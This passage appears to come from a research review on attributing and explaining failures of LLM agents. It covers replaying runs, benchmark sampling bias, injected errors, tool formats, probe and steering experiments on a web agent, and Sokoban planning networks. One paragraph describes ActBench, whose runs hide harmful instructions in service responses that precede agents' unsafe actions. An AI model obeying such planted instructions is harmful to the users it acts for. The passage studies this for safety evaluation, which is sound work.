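Restoring the environment lets a researcher change what the agent has read while keeping the rest of the world the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to its history should run this test, or use a method that others have validated with such tests. They distinguish the environment's state $s_t$, such as the shop's database, from the running program's state $p_t$, such as its random number generator, and combine them into the executable state $x_t = (s_t, p_t)$. The researcher keeps $x_t$, replaces the history $h_t$ with an edited version $h_t'$, and lets the same agent continue.

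| Manipulation | What changes | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | The researcher corrects errors in place | The agent's note gives the right order number |
| Provenance swap | The same words come from a different source | The note appears as a message from the customer |
| Placebo | Harmless text of the same length replaces part of the history | Notes about a completed delivery replace the earlier refusals |
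| Injected error | The researcher adds an error, an outdated value or a summary | A correct note now gives the old 14-day limit |

The placebo separates the effect of the history's content from the effect of its length. The provenance swap tests whether the agent trusts a claim because of its source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study of short mathematical and logical arguments in which changing only the source of a wrong claim raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

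These edits measure the effect of what the agent reads while the environment stays fixed. This is a problem if the error has already changed the environment. Suppose the agent has refunded the March kettle and the researcher edits its history to show a refund for the May kettle. The history now contradicts the database, which would not happen in a normal run. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the researcher has to return to a point before the refund or change the history and the database together.

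The edited histories can also supply prompts for activation patching. A provenance swap is particularly suitable because the two prompts contain the same claim and differ only in its source. If the markers for the two sources have the same length, every later word keeps its position. A healed history may need realignment because a correction can be longer than the error it replaces.

### Identical snapshots that continue differently

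All of these comparisons assume that the restored run is equivalent to the original. A *replay certificate* is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original when nobody has changed anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restoring identical data is not enough to ensure equivalence, so the certificate is needed even when the restored data match the saved data.

The researchers used AgentCE-Bench, a test environment whose tool calls can fail at random. A program that knew the correct answers continued each run and retried failed calls, with up to ten attempts at each part of the task. The test used no language model. The researchers compared snapshots by their hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. The hashes matched in every state they tried with random failures switched off. Comparing hashes also revealed all 45 single-field changes that the researchers made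 deliberately.

They then switched random failures on and tested 24 states. Each restored process received the same random seed as the live run.

| What the researchers restored | Runs that differed from the live run, 5% failure rate | Runs that differed, 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot only | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot and position in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Whole run replayed from the beginning | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

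A seed determines a fixed sequence of random numbers. Suppose this sequence makes the first two tool calls succeed and the third fail, and the researcher saves the state after the second call. In the live run, the next call fails. The snapshot doesn't record the current position in the sequence, so a restored copy starts the sequence from the beginning and its next call succeeds.

For the same reason, copies can all agree and still be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies of each snapshot, and the five agreed in all 24 states at both failure rates because each had started the sequence from the same place. Comparing copies can't reveal an omission they all share, so the researcher has to compare them with a separate reference, either the live run or one replayed from the beginning.

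The final result was the same in all 24 states because the program retried until it succeeded, so checking only the outcomes would have missed every difference. It is unclear how much such differences would affect a language model, which might respond to an error message by trying another tool. The numbers also depend on the set-up. When all runs shared one fixed seed, 18 and 24 of the 24 snapshots diverged.

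A researcher can fairly compare two continuations that start from the same imperfect copy, but the result may not apply to the original failure. If a refund failed because the payment service timed out, and no restored run has that timeout, the researcher is explaining a different run.

The certificate a benchmark needs depends on what it measures. A claim about the exact course of one run requires the restored run to match the live run at every step. Success rates over new random draws, such as the causal repair scores in ReplayRCA, require only that restored and live runs have similar distributions of outcomes, within a margin the researchers set in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured certificate of either kind in the earlier methods they examined, including CausalFlow, Causal Agent Replay and *Who&When Pro*. Those methods may restore runs correctly, but nobody has reported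 how often they do.

### Which runs enter the sample

Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ in the agent's trajectory distribution. Benchmark designers keep some runs and discard others. If they keep a run with probability $s(\tau)$, the runs in the benchmark follow a different distribution:

$$P_{\text{bench}}(\tau) = \frac{P(\tau)\,s(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,s(\tau')}$$

Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 failures are occasional and 20 are systematic, and a benchmark's designers filter for failures that recur. If the filter keeps 10 per cent of the occasional failures and 90 per cent of the systematic ones, the benchmark has 8 occasional and 18 systematic failures, and the systematic share rises from 20 to 69 per cent. ReplayRCA's calibration on OpsWorld also favours recurring failures, which makes sense for testing repairs but not for estimating how common each kind of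 failure is.

The mix of tasks in a benchmark can also produce a result that looks like a finding about the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs for testing agent safety, some of which contain hidden harmful instructions. Of the tasks they could classify, 84.6 per cent hid the instructions in a service's response rather than a local file. Instructions in service responses also preceded 84.9 per cent of the unsafe actions in the classified runs, but this high share doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to them, because most of the tasks put the instructions there. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, the researchers could not tell which location was more dangerous (odds ratio 1.15, interval 0.63 to 2.02).

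The sample also needs successful runs for comparison, and these can be scarce. On τ-bench, only Llama models succeeded often enough to give Naagarajan and Streif a reference group. Collecting more runs did not solve this, so they compared model families on school arithmetic instead. Run length can also mislead, because failed runs were longer than successful ones on the airline tasks but slightly shorter on the shop tasks. Designers can match successful and failed runs by length within each kind of task. They should also vary the model that plays the customer, because the choice of model strongly affected the text-based detector.

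### Traces of injected errors

The most important choice may be whether to use natural or injected failures. Injecting a failure makes its cause known, but it can also leave cues in the faulty step that are unrelated to its effect. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether a method could find the labelled step from such cues. One test used a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without seeing the task or any other step, so it cannot check whether a step contradicts what happened earlier.

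In *Who&When Pro*, two of the eight text-based agent systems record the agent's reasoning. The classifier, using only that reasoning, found the injected error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays a text game about household objects, and in 95.2 per cent of 3,276 runs of smolagents. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found 58.8 per cent of the ALFAgent errors.

ALFAgent's runs also contain an obvious trace of the injection. *Who&When Pro* adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make it err, then resumes the run. In ALFAgent the resumed steps contain no reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored 99.7 to 100 per cent. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps without changing the error, and the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The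 two untrained judges given the same test lost at most 9 points. The small models had evidently learned to rely on where the reasoning stops.

The classifier's success is harder to interpret. In one run, the agent argues that a CD can replace a cellphone because both are small media devices. A careful reader might recognise that mistake from the step alone. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests can't show whether the classifier detects plainly stated mistakes or wording that injection produced.

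A second benchmark, AFTraj, allows a comparison with natural failures. The methods Xu and Gao tested on it included a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations as that model read a run.

| Method | All 163 failures | Natural failures | Injected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| Words of the current step | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |

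The probe is first overall only because 66.3 per cent of the failures are injected. If $p$ is the injected share, it ties with DeepSeek when

$$77.8p + 30.9(1-p) = 63.9p + 54.5(1-p)$$

which gives $p \approx 0.63$. With slightly fewer injected failures, DeepSeek would be first. The kind of task may explain part of the difference, because all the coding failures were injected. On the 68 failures in agentic tasks, the probe's advantage on injected errors shrank from 46.9 to 8.5 points, and the interval included zero.

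A separate experiment on 468 failures in agentic tasks gives better evidence about wording. A classifier that used the words found 64.2 per cent of injected errors, compared with 44.6 per cent for one that used only features such as a step's position and length. On natural failures, the word classifier did no better than the other (58.1 against 63.1 per cent), so the words helped only when the errors were injected.

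This is a particular risk for research on activations, because a probe that detects unusual wording could be mistaken for one that detects the internal cause of an error. Designers can reduce the risk by giving resumed steps the same format as the rest, reporting how well simple rules based on words and position perform, and scoring natural failures separately. They can also plant the trigger in an input, such as an old memo, and let the agent make the mistake without being told to.

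### The same actions in another tool format

An agent's failures also depend on how the scaffold describes its tools. The shop could offer one function for refunds, a general function whose first argument is "refund", or a sequence of calls that opens a transaction, fills in each field and commits it. All three can produce the same change in the database. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared such formats by writing a program that translates every call into the same underlying actions. They tested nine open models on 32 equivalent formats and two closed models on 13 of them, with 2,748 tasks.

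Success rates ranged from 0 to 97 per cent across models and formats. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. One version trained on only the original format, and the other trained on seven formats, including the original.

| Tool format | Before training | Trained on the original format | Trained on seven formats |
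|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 82% | 81% |
| All functions merged into one | 36% | 47% | 79% |
| Refund split into a transaction | 28% | 30% | 62% |
| Agent must first look up the available functions | 7% | 13% | 75% |

The gains extended to new combinations of familiar changes, but not to new kinds of change. Liu and colleagues also confirmed the effect on existing benchmarks. For example, merging all the functions in the shop tasks of τ²-bench lowered Qwen3.5-27B's success rate by 30 percentage points.

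The format changes the kind of failure as well as the number. With merged functions, models often called a function that didn't exist and got stuck. Transactions failed because models skipped or repeated a required call. When models first had to look up the functions, they often made calls that ran but contained wrong values. Someone who studies a single format could therefore mistake a problem with that format for a general weakness of the agent.

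Liu and colleagues' translation program can help separate formatting errors from wrong decisions. Liu and colleagues reran the tasks and accepted incorrectly formatted calls if the program could identify the intended action. If the refund agent succeeds under this rule, it had chosen the right action but written it incorrectly. If it still refunds the March kettle, a formatting error does not explain the failure. The older and smaller models often improved under this rule when the functions were merged, while the two Qwen3.5 models made almost no formatting errors.

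A mechanistic explanation of a wrong refund should hold in at least two equivalent formats, unless its author claims to explain only one. Aghzal and colleagues' probe lost much of its steering effect after a small change to the list of actions, so this requirement would rule out some results that look strong in a single format.

### Directions that change during a conversation

Even in one format, the same direction in a model's activations may not keep its meaning throughout a run. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, then applied it after each turn of a conversation. For each question $q_i$ with a factual answer $a_i^+$ and a non-factual one $a_i^-$, they subtracted the probe's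 scores $\phi$ and added up the results:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

A positive margin means that the probe rates the factual answers higher overall, and a negative margin means the reverse.

An instruction to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, followed by two examples, was enough to make the margin negative. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which one was factual. They retrained it on examples with this instruction so that it would work both with and without the instruction, but it still failed in longer conversations. When the model played a character who made claims about chakras, the margin became negative for questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same for general science questions.

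The model's answers changed too, with accuracy falling from 77.8 per cent to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts. The activations may therefore reflect the role the model is playing. Lampinen and colleagues favour this interpretation, partly because the margin changed much less after clearly fictional stories. In separate experiments, steering with the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

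These were a small number of unusual conversations in which no agent used tools, so the results do not show how often the problem would occur in a shop. But a refund agent's context also grows, and its earlier decisions become part of what it reads. A probe that detects at step 2 whether a refund is due might, by step 9, detect whether the agent has committed to paying it. Researchers can check this by training a probe on early steps and reporting its accuracy separately for later steps, using tasks that were not in the training set. A single average over all steps could hide a reversal near the end.

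### Open models and closed agents

Patching and probing require access to a model's internals, but the companies behind the strongest agents do not publish their models' weights. A public benchmark therefore has to use open-weight models, whose failures may differ from those of the agents people most want to understand.

There is some evidence of such differences. In Liu and colleagues' tests, changing the tool format changed the two closed models' success rates by 32 percentage points. Those models had most trouble with formats that listed many functions, while most open models had more trouble when one action required several calls. Two closed models are too few for a general comparison. Model size may also matter. Lampinen and colleagues found strong changes in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, somewhat weaker ones in the 12-billion model and little change in the 4-billion model. If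 this pattern continues, tests on small open models will overstate how stable probes are in larger systems.

Runs of closed models are also harder to replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of four comparable responses matched, whereas all 34 matched on a system they controlled. The hosted test was very small, and the service may have ignored the seed. Researchers could still compare success rates over many runs of a hosted model, but they may be unable to reproduce a particular failure.

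Feeding a closed agent's transcript to an open model and examining the open model's activations does not show why the closed model chose the wrong refund, because those activations only show how the open model processes the transcript. This is true even though Lampinen and colleagues found that conversations written by other models changed Gemma's activations in much the same way as Gemma's own conversations did.

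A more defensible design would use the same environment for open and closed agents. Researchers can edit histories, replace tool results and change tool formats without access to weights, so they can test whether the same input triggers the same failure in both agents. They would score claims about components only on the open one. A shared trigger would be a reason to look for a shared mechanism, but not proof of one. Aghzal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the same circuits recur even across different types of agent. The closed model's developer could treat an explanation from the open model as a hypothesis and test it with the same cases and scoring program.

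## A case study of web agents that invent page elements

Live websites meet few of the conditions for a fair test, but Aghzal and colleagues used them in their November 2026 study to see how well the standard interpretability tools explain a realistic failure. The agent tries to click on or type into an element that isn't on the page.

### An action that is not on the list

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and its tasks came from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark for web agents. At each step, the scaffold gave the model the task, a simplified version of the page, a list of available actions and up to three of the agent's previous steps. The model had to write one sentence of reasoning and then copy an action from the list. The prompt forbade, in capital letters, any action outside the list.

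Each action contains a *selector*, a short piece of code that identifies a page element. In one example from the position paper, Aghzal and colleagues asked the agent to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. The agent tried to type "Tesla Model 3" into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the page had no such box. It could have clicked the "Shop" link in the header. The researchers call an action hallucinated if it does not appear in the list. By this definition, the agent invented 32.6 per cent of its 2,071 actions over 300 runs.

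To support their view that the failure is trajectory-level, they used the logit lens to read the model's intermediate activations as words. When the agent was about to invent an element, the last seven of the model's 28 layers (21 to 27, counting from 0) settled on words such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore". Layer 24 often produced the Chinese word for "search" before later layers switched to English, which suggests that the model selected the idea of searching before the word for it. Before valid actions, the same seven layers settled on text from the page.

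The lens does not show where the idea came from. The agent may have had a general plan to search, but "Search make, model, or keyword" is an oddly specific label, so the model may have remembered something like it from its training data. A simulated website for a fictional car dealer could help separate these explanations.

The definition also covers simple copying errors. If the agent tries to click a real link but gets one character of its selector wrong, that action is not on the list either. The label therefore cannot serve as the ground truth for a trajectory-level failure. A benchmark would also need evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

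### Breaking and boosting components

Aghzal and colleagues first looked for components responsible for the choice. On valid steps, they multiplied the output of one feed-forward block at a time by ten. In a separate test on the same kind of step, they added random noise to one attention head at a time. They measured how each change affected the probability that the *selector value*, the part of the selector that names the element, would start with a valid token. Most components had little effect. The clearest exception was the feed-forward block in layer 20, which favoured valid elements.

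Some interventions made the agent produce invalid selectors, but the researchers argue that these differ from those it invents without intervention. Amplifying layer 15 turned one valid selector value into "VAR-" followed by a 1 and a long row of zeros, which does not resemble a plausible search box. The contrast is weaker in some other examples, where amplifying the same layer turned another value into "guides" and amplifying layer 26 produced "discussion". Multiplying an output by ten also gives later layers inputs they would not normally receive, the context distortion that Geng and colleagues found in circuits. The experiment therefore shows that these interventions do not reproduce the usual failure, but it is weak evidence that no single component matters much.

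The researchers then changed several components at once, amplifying attention heads and weakening feed-forward blocks. The fix rate is the share of invented actions that became valid, and the break rate is the share of valid actions that became invented.

| Attention heads amplified | Feed-forward blocks | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in layer 22, threefold | Layers 22–24 halved | 8.9% | 2.4% |
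| All in layer 22, threefold | Unchanged | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| All in layers 22 and 27, threefold | Unchanged | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Ten whose attention differed most between valid and invented actions, threefold | Layers 22–24 halved | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| Ten with the largest effects in the noise test, threefold | Layers 22–24 halved | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| One in layer 25, tenfold | Layer 20 amplified tenfold | 0.2% | 100% |

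The first row is the best of more than 40 settings, so it would probably do slightly worse on new pages. Its percentages are consistent with a sample of 528 invented and 591 valid actions, which would mean 47 repairs and 14 new errors. Adjusting the ten heads with the largest effects in the noise test worked less well than adjusting the ten that merely differed in attention, so testing heads one at a time was a poor guide to which ones to adjust.

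Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components. That is plausible, although failing to find a good combination doesn't prove that none exists. The study lacks a faithfulness test for this agent error. Such a test would have to check whether the named components reproduce the agent's specific mistake, such as inventing the search box on CarMax, because almost any strong intervention can make the agent write an invalid selector.

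### Which part of the prompt matters

For activation patching, the researchers selected steps where the model began the selector value with "Search". They added noise to the model's representation of one part of the prompt, then restored the original activations at one layer and position at a time. The table shows the probability of "Search" after the noise and the largest increase that any restoration produced.

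| Part of the prompt with noise | Probability of "Search" | Recovery, residual stream | Recovery, attention | Recovery, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 0.672 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Start of the selector | 0.682 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Action list | 0.325 | 0.360 | 0.075 | 0.067 |

The action list clearly matters, but the recovery of 0.360 is poor evidence about where in the model its influence lies. It comes from restoring the state at layer 27, the last layer, apparently at the position from which the model predicts the word. Restoring that state would restore the original prediction by construction, whatever the noise had damaged earlier. The task description's largest recovery came from the same place. If this reading is right, adding each recovery to the probability with noise should give the probability without noise, and the two sums do nearly match,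 at 0.685 for the action list and 0.684 for the task description.

The smaller recoveries are more informative about location. Attention had its largest effect in layer 22, whose heads also differed most between valid and invented actions. The comparison between parts of the prompt may also favour the action list, because the list is usually much longer than the task description and adding noise to it destroys more information.

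Even if the action list is the main influence, nobody knows which of its properties matters. A researcher can swap the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum in a prompt, but an action list has no such obvious replacement. The agent might invent a search box because the list is long, because the useful link is near the bottom, or because another entry contains the word "search". These properties vary together on live pages, but a researcher could vary them one at a time in a simulated website to find which one triggers the error.

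The list is also not always the agent's only source. When the chosen element also appeared in the agent's history, corrupting the list did not change the choice. An average over all valid steps would therefore mix steps where the agent needs the list with steps where it does not. To test completeness, a benchmark would need to record every place in the prompt where the agent could have found its answer.

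### Removing the chosen action

Live websites provided no matched pairs for patching, so the researchers tried to create some by removing the valid action the agent had chosen at the first step and rerunning the agent. The agent invented an element in only 38 per cent of cases. It chose another valid action in the other 62 per cent, as Aghzal and colleagues explain on their project page.

They also compared what happened next. The word overlap in the table is the number of words that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on at least one of them.

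| Step | Both runs chose the same element | Word overlap between pages | Change in the rate of invented actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | +38.0 points |
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.52 | −8.5 points |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.63 | −6.7 points |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.67 | +12.1 points |

Aghzal and colleagues call this a cascading divergence and conclude that later activations cannot be meaningfully swapped between the two runs. That conclusion is reasonable, but some divergence was inevitable because removing the chosen link forces the agent to do something else, which will often lead to another page. Since the websites were live, two runs might also have diverged without any edit. A replay certificate would be needed to show how much of the divergence the edit caused. The overlap also rose after step 1, perhaps because pages on one site share menus and footers.

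The first step is more promising than one might expect from the 38 per cent figure. In those cases, the two prompts share the same page, task and history and differ by one entry in the list, yet one leads to a valid action and the other to an invented one. Researchers could patch activations between the prompts without following the rest of the runs. They would have to replace the entry with another of the same length, because deleting it shifts everything after it. The result would explain only what happens when the agent's preferred option is removed, and the CarMax failure may have a different cause. To compare whole runs, researchers would need a benchmark environment they can restore, which live websites cannot provide.

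### Predicting the error before it appears

Probes gave the most encouraging results. Aghzal and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer at three positions: the end of the prompt, the start of the selector and the start of the selector value. They split the data by run, so no run contributed to both training and testing. They used 1,433 actions for training, 282 for development and 356 for testing.

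The best probe, in layer 18, reached an AUROC of 0.80 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers take this as evidence that the model's invention of a page element is already determined by that point.

The probe may instead detect that the model is likely to invent an element. A page with no obvious link to the goal would raise that risk before the model had chosen an action. The prompt also includes a verdict on each of the agent's recent steps, so the probe could use recent failures to predict another. To test whether the model has already decided, a researcher could sample many actions from the same prompt. If the model invents an element half the time, the activations at the end of the prompt cannot contain a final decision, because they are identical in every sample.

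The signal was much stronger at the two later positions, even in the first layer. That layer has done little processing, which suggests that the probe can rely on the text the agent has just written. For example, an invented selector may begin in a form that is rare in the supplied lists. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only that text, like the one Xu and Gao used to find injected errors, would show how much the activations add.

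### Steering towards valid elements

The researchers then used the probes to steer the agent. If $w$ contains the probe's weights and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each activation dimension in the training data, the steering direction is

$$\hat{v} = -\,\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}$$

with the division applied to each dimension separately. The minus sign makes the direction point towards valid actions. The strength $\alpha$ determines how much of it they add to the activations. The table gives fix and break rates, in that order.

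| Strength $\alpha$ | Start of selector, layer 17 | End of prompt, layer 18 | Start of selector value, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% / 0.0% | 14.6% / 0.8% | 14.6% / 4.6% |
| 20 | 75.6% / 3.1% | 36.6% / 1.5% | 46.3% / 10.1% |
| 40 | 85.4% / 7.0% | 41.5% / 10.8% | 46.3% / 19.4% |
| 60 | 48.8% / 30.2% | 29.3% / 29.5% | 12.2% / 57.4% |
| 80 | 0.0% / 96.9% | 0.0% / 100.0% | 0.0% / 100.0% |

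The study's best-known results, an AUROC of 0.80 and a fix rate of 85 per cent, come from different positions in the text. At the end of the prompt, where the probe gives the earliest warning, steering fixed at most 41.5 per cent of the inventions and broke 10.8 per cent of the valid actions. Steering worked best at the start of the selector, after the agent had written its sentence of reasoning and chosen whether to click or type.

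Position also affects the comparison with the component experiments. Steering seems to work about ten times as well as the best joint intervention (85.4 against 8.9 per cent), but the researchers made the joint interventions at the start of the selector value. Steering there fixed at most 46.3 per cent, which is still far more than 8.9 per cent, and at that fix rate it broke at least 10.1 per cent. A single direction in the residual stream can combine small contributions from many components, so the failure may be easier to locate as a direction than as a set of heads.

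The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 41 invented and 129 valid actions, in which the best setting repaired 35 inventions and caused 9 new errors. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fix rate is about 72 to 93 per cent. If the rates at that setting held for all the agent's actions, steering would lower the share of inventions from 32.6 to about 9.5 per cent, and about half of those would be new errors caused by steering.

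The fix rate counts an action as repaired if it becomes valid, even if it doesn't help with the task. An agent looking for a Tesla could click a link to the company's job adverts and still raise the fix rate. This makes the fix rate too lenient as a test of actionability, which would also have to check whether the agent completes more tasks.

The steering effect also depended on format. Aghzal and colleagues replaced the JSON action list with a numbered list of the same selectors and had the model answer in the new format too. At a strength of 40, the same steering direction fixed 58.1 per cent of inventions, down from 85.4 per cent with JSON, while the break rate stayed at 7.0 per cent. The fix rate fell by a similar amount at lower strengths, and the probes also predicted inventions much less well.

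The researchers conclude that the direction mixes information about the failure with information about the format. The results support this, but the direction cannot be only a marker of JSON, because it fixed more than half of the inventions. The researchers could not have found this mixing using trajectories in only one format.

### Features without an obvious meaning

The last experiment used a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained for this model. It has 131,072 features, of which an average of 64 are active per token. Aghzal and colleagues compared how strongly each feature in layer 27 responded to valid and invented actions. They then looked at which word each of the ten features whose responses differed most promoted, and found that most of these words had nothing to do with the failure.

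This fits their expectation that autoencoders trained on ordinary text do badly on agents, but the experiment is a weak test of it. They chose layer 27 because it had the highest recovery in the patching experiment, and its recovery was probably high only because the last layer determines the output. The steering results point to layers 17 and 18 instead. Features in the last layer may mostly represent the next word, and we can't tell what activates a feature from the word it promotes.

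A better test would compare an autoencoder trained on text with one trained on agent runs, at the layers where steering works. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on multi-step agent runs for two larger models, so suitable data exist. A benchmark would also have to define what counts as a correct feature. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether the autoencoder failed to find the concept or they failed to recognise it.

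### Whether more careful experiments would be enough

In their position paper, Aghzal and colleagues consider whether the study's difficulties reflect its experiments rather than the limits of existing tools. They accept that careful use of the tools can give partial insights, as their own results do, but argue that these are not full, actionable explanations. When many components share responsibility, testing them one at a time misses their joint effects, and testing combinations soon becomes impractical.

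Qwen2.5-7B has 784 attention heads, which make about 307,000 pairs and 80 million groups of three. Researchers can use attribution patching or subnetwork probing to avoid testing every group. The study used cruder methods, amplifying blocks tenfold and adding noise to heads, so it doesn't show that attribution patching or subnetwork probing would fail.

The reply also claims that comparable runs are hard to construct. This is a serious problem on live websites, but researchers have solved it in simpler environments. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system in which an agent must archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Background events show that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked. A program can compute the correct state from the history at any point.

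They created pairs of prompts whose histories differed only in that one included an additional lock change. In 75 of these histories, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before the additional change locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases. When the researchers removed its earlier notes but kept the commands and observations, it did so in only 10. The outdated notes were therefore a trigger for many of these errors. The web study lacks this kind of ground truth. With the notes present, fresh reasoning reduced the errors from 31 to 21.

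Patching between matched pairs does not always produce an explanation. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed in the verb of the request. Copying the state of one layer at the last position of the prompt restored the decision to call a tool in all held-out prompts. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) used 80 pairs of runs that differed in whether one tool call depended on another. Patching changed what the researchers could read about that dependency from later activations, but never moved the agent's next call towards the alternative.

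*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an agent that moves through a grid described in text. The researchers could often read the agent's situation from its activations, but editing those activations gave them little control over its moves. Inserting reasoning text from another decision influenced the moves much more.

The objection is therefore right about one of the two obstacles. Diverging runs are not a reason to abandon existing causal tools, because researchers can construct fair comparisons if they control the environment. It is less clear that these tools can explain a decision that depends on several earlier steps. The position paper is compatible with this answer, since it says only that current methods cannot handle such settings yet.

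### One model and one kind of error

The study covers one small model from 2024 and one type of failure. Larger models also make this mistake. The position paper cites earlier work in which even the strongest models invented page elements when they could only click, scroll, type and hover, but nobody has shown that the mistake has the same internal causes in these models. Aghzal and colleagues argue that the same difficulties arise in robots, tool-using agents and coding agents, citing behavioural studies in which early mistakes spread to later steps. This makes it plausible that the methods would struggle with those agents too, but the researchers did not test this.

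Whether an element counts as invented also depends on the scaffold. A program builds the action list from the page, so if it overlooks a real search box, an agent that uses the box is counted as having invented it. If the scaffold instead lets the agent choose an action by its number, the agent has no selector to write, and the measured failure would almost disappear. The agent might still follow a plan that doesn't suit the website, for example by choosing a useless link.

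## Internal states of game-playing and tool-using agents

The web-agent study had no independent record of what the agent was trying to do. In a board game, researchers can check a claim about an agent's internal plan against the exact position after every move, which a program can compute, and against the agent's later moves, which show which plan it carried out. They can create a similar check for language-model agents by writing requests whose correct answer they control.

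### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the failure is obvious.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a small network that plays this game. Each of its three layers keeps a grid of activations that matches the board, and the network runs through all three layers three times before every move. It was trained with reinforcement learning and has no built-in model of how moves change the board.

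Bush and colleagues hypothesized that the network stores a plan square by square. Using the finished game, they labelled each square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or with "never" if it wouldn't. They labelled the agent's own path in a similar way. Probes given the activations at a single square predicted these labels far better than probes given the board itself. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it could hardly have computed the plan on its own.

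To test whether the network uses this plan, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the activation at square $(x,y)$ and $w_k$ is the probe's vector for answer $k$. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases when the intervention targeted its own path, depending on the layer, and in 56 to 81 per cent when it targeted the box's path. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 28 to 34 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent, respectively. Results varied widely between random vectors, so comparing against only one would have been unreliable.

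In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the researchers set a stricter test on a network of the same design. They say that a network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model can predict future actions from its activations, and if changing those activations changes the actions to match the new prediction. They used difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones, and edited the activations $h$ only as far as necessary:

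$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

where $p$ is the probe's vector and $\alpha$ the reading they wanted.

The edit changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. It often seemed to fail when the new push would obviously have ruined the level, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, which was 82.5 per cent. Edits based on the probe for the agent's own path did much worse on these two measures, at 7.1 and 20.7 per cent, although the probe predicted the path fairly well (an F1 score of 72.3, where 100 is perfect). A benchmark that scored only prediction would have missed most of this difference.

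The 2024 study also explains a failure. The network solved some levels only when the researchers made it wait six steps before its first move. Without the wait, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The probes showed that the plan kept growing longer and more accurate during the wait. Taufeeque and colleagues are moderately confident that waiting helps because the network otherwise commits to moves before its plan is long enough. The network also gains planning time without intervention by walking in circles at the start of a level. About 75 per cent of these early circles disappeared when the researchers imposed the six-step wait.

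### From probes to the network's weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network without probes. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each holding one number per square, and classed 59 as *path channels*. In these, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction.

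To test this classification, the researchers erased what a set of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. Editing the path channels to control the agent also succeeded more often than editing along the probes' vectors, at 86.3 against 82.5 per cent for boxes and 53.2 against 20.7 per cent for the agent. The researchers attribute this difference to the probes having given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

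With the plan located, they could read from the weights how the network builds it:

1. The network marks a few squares next to boxes, targets and the agent.
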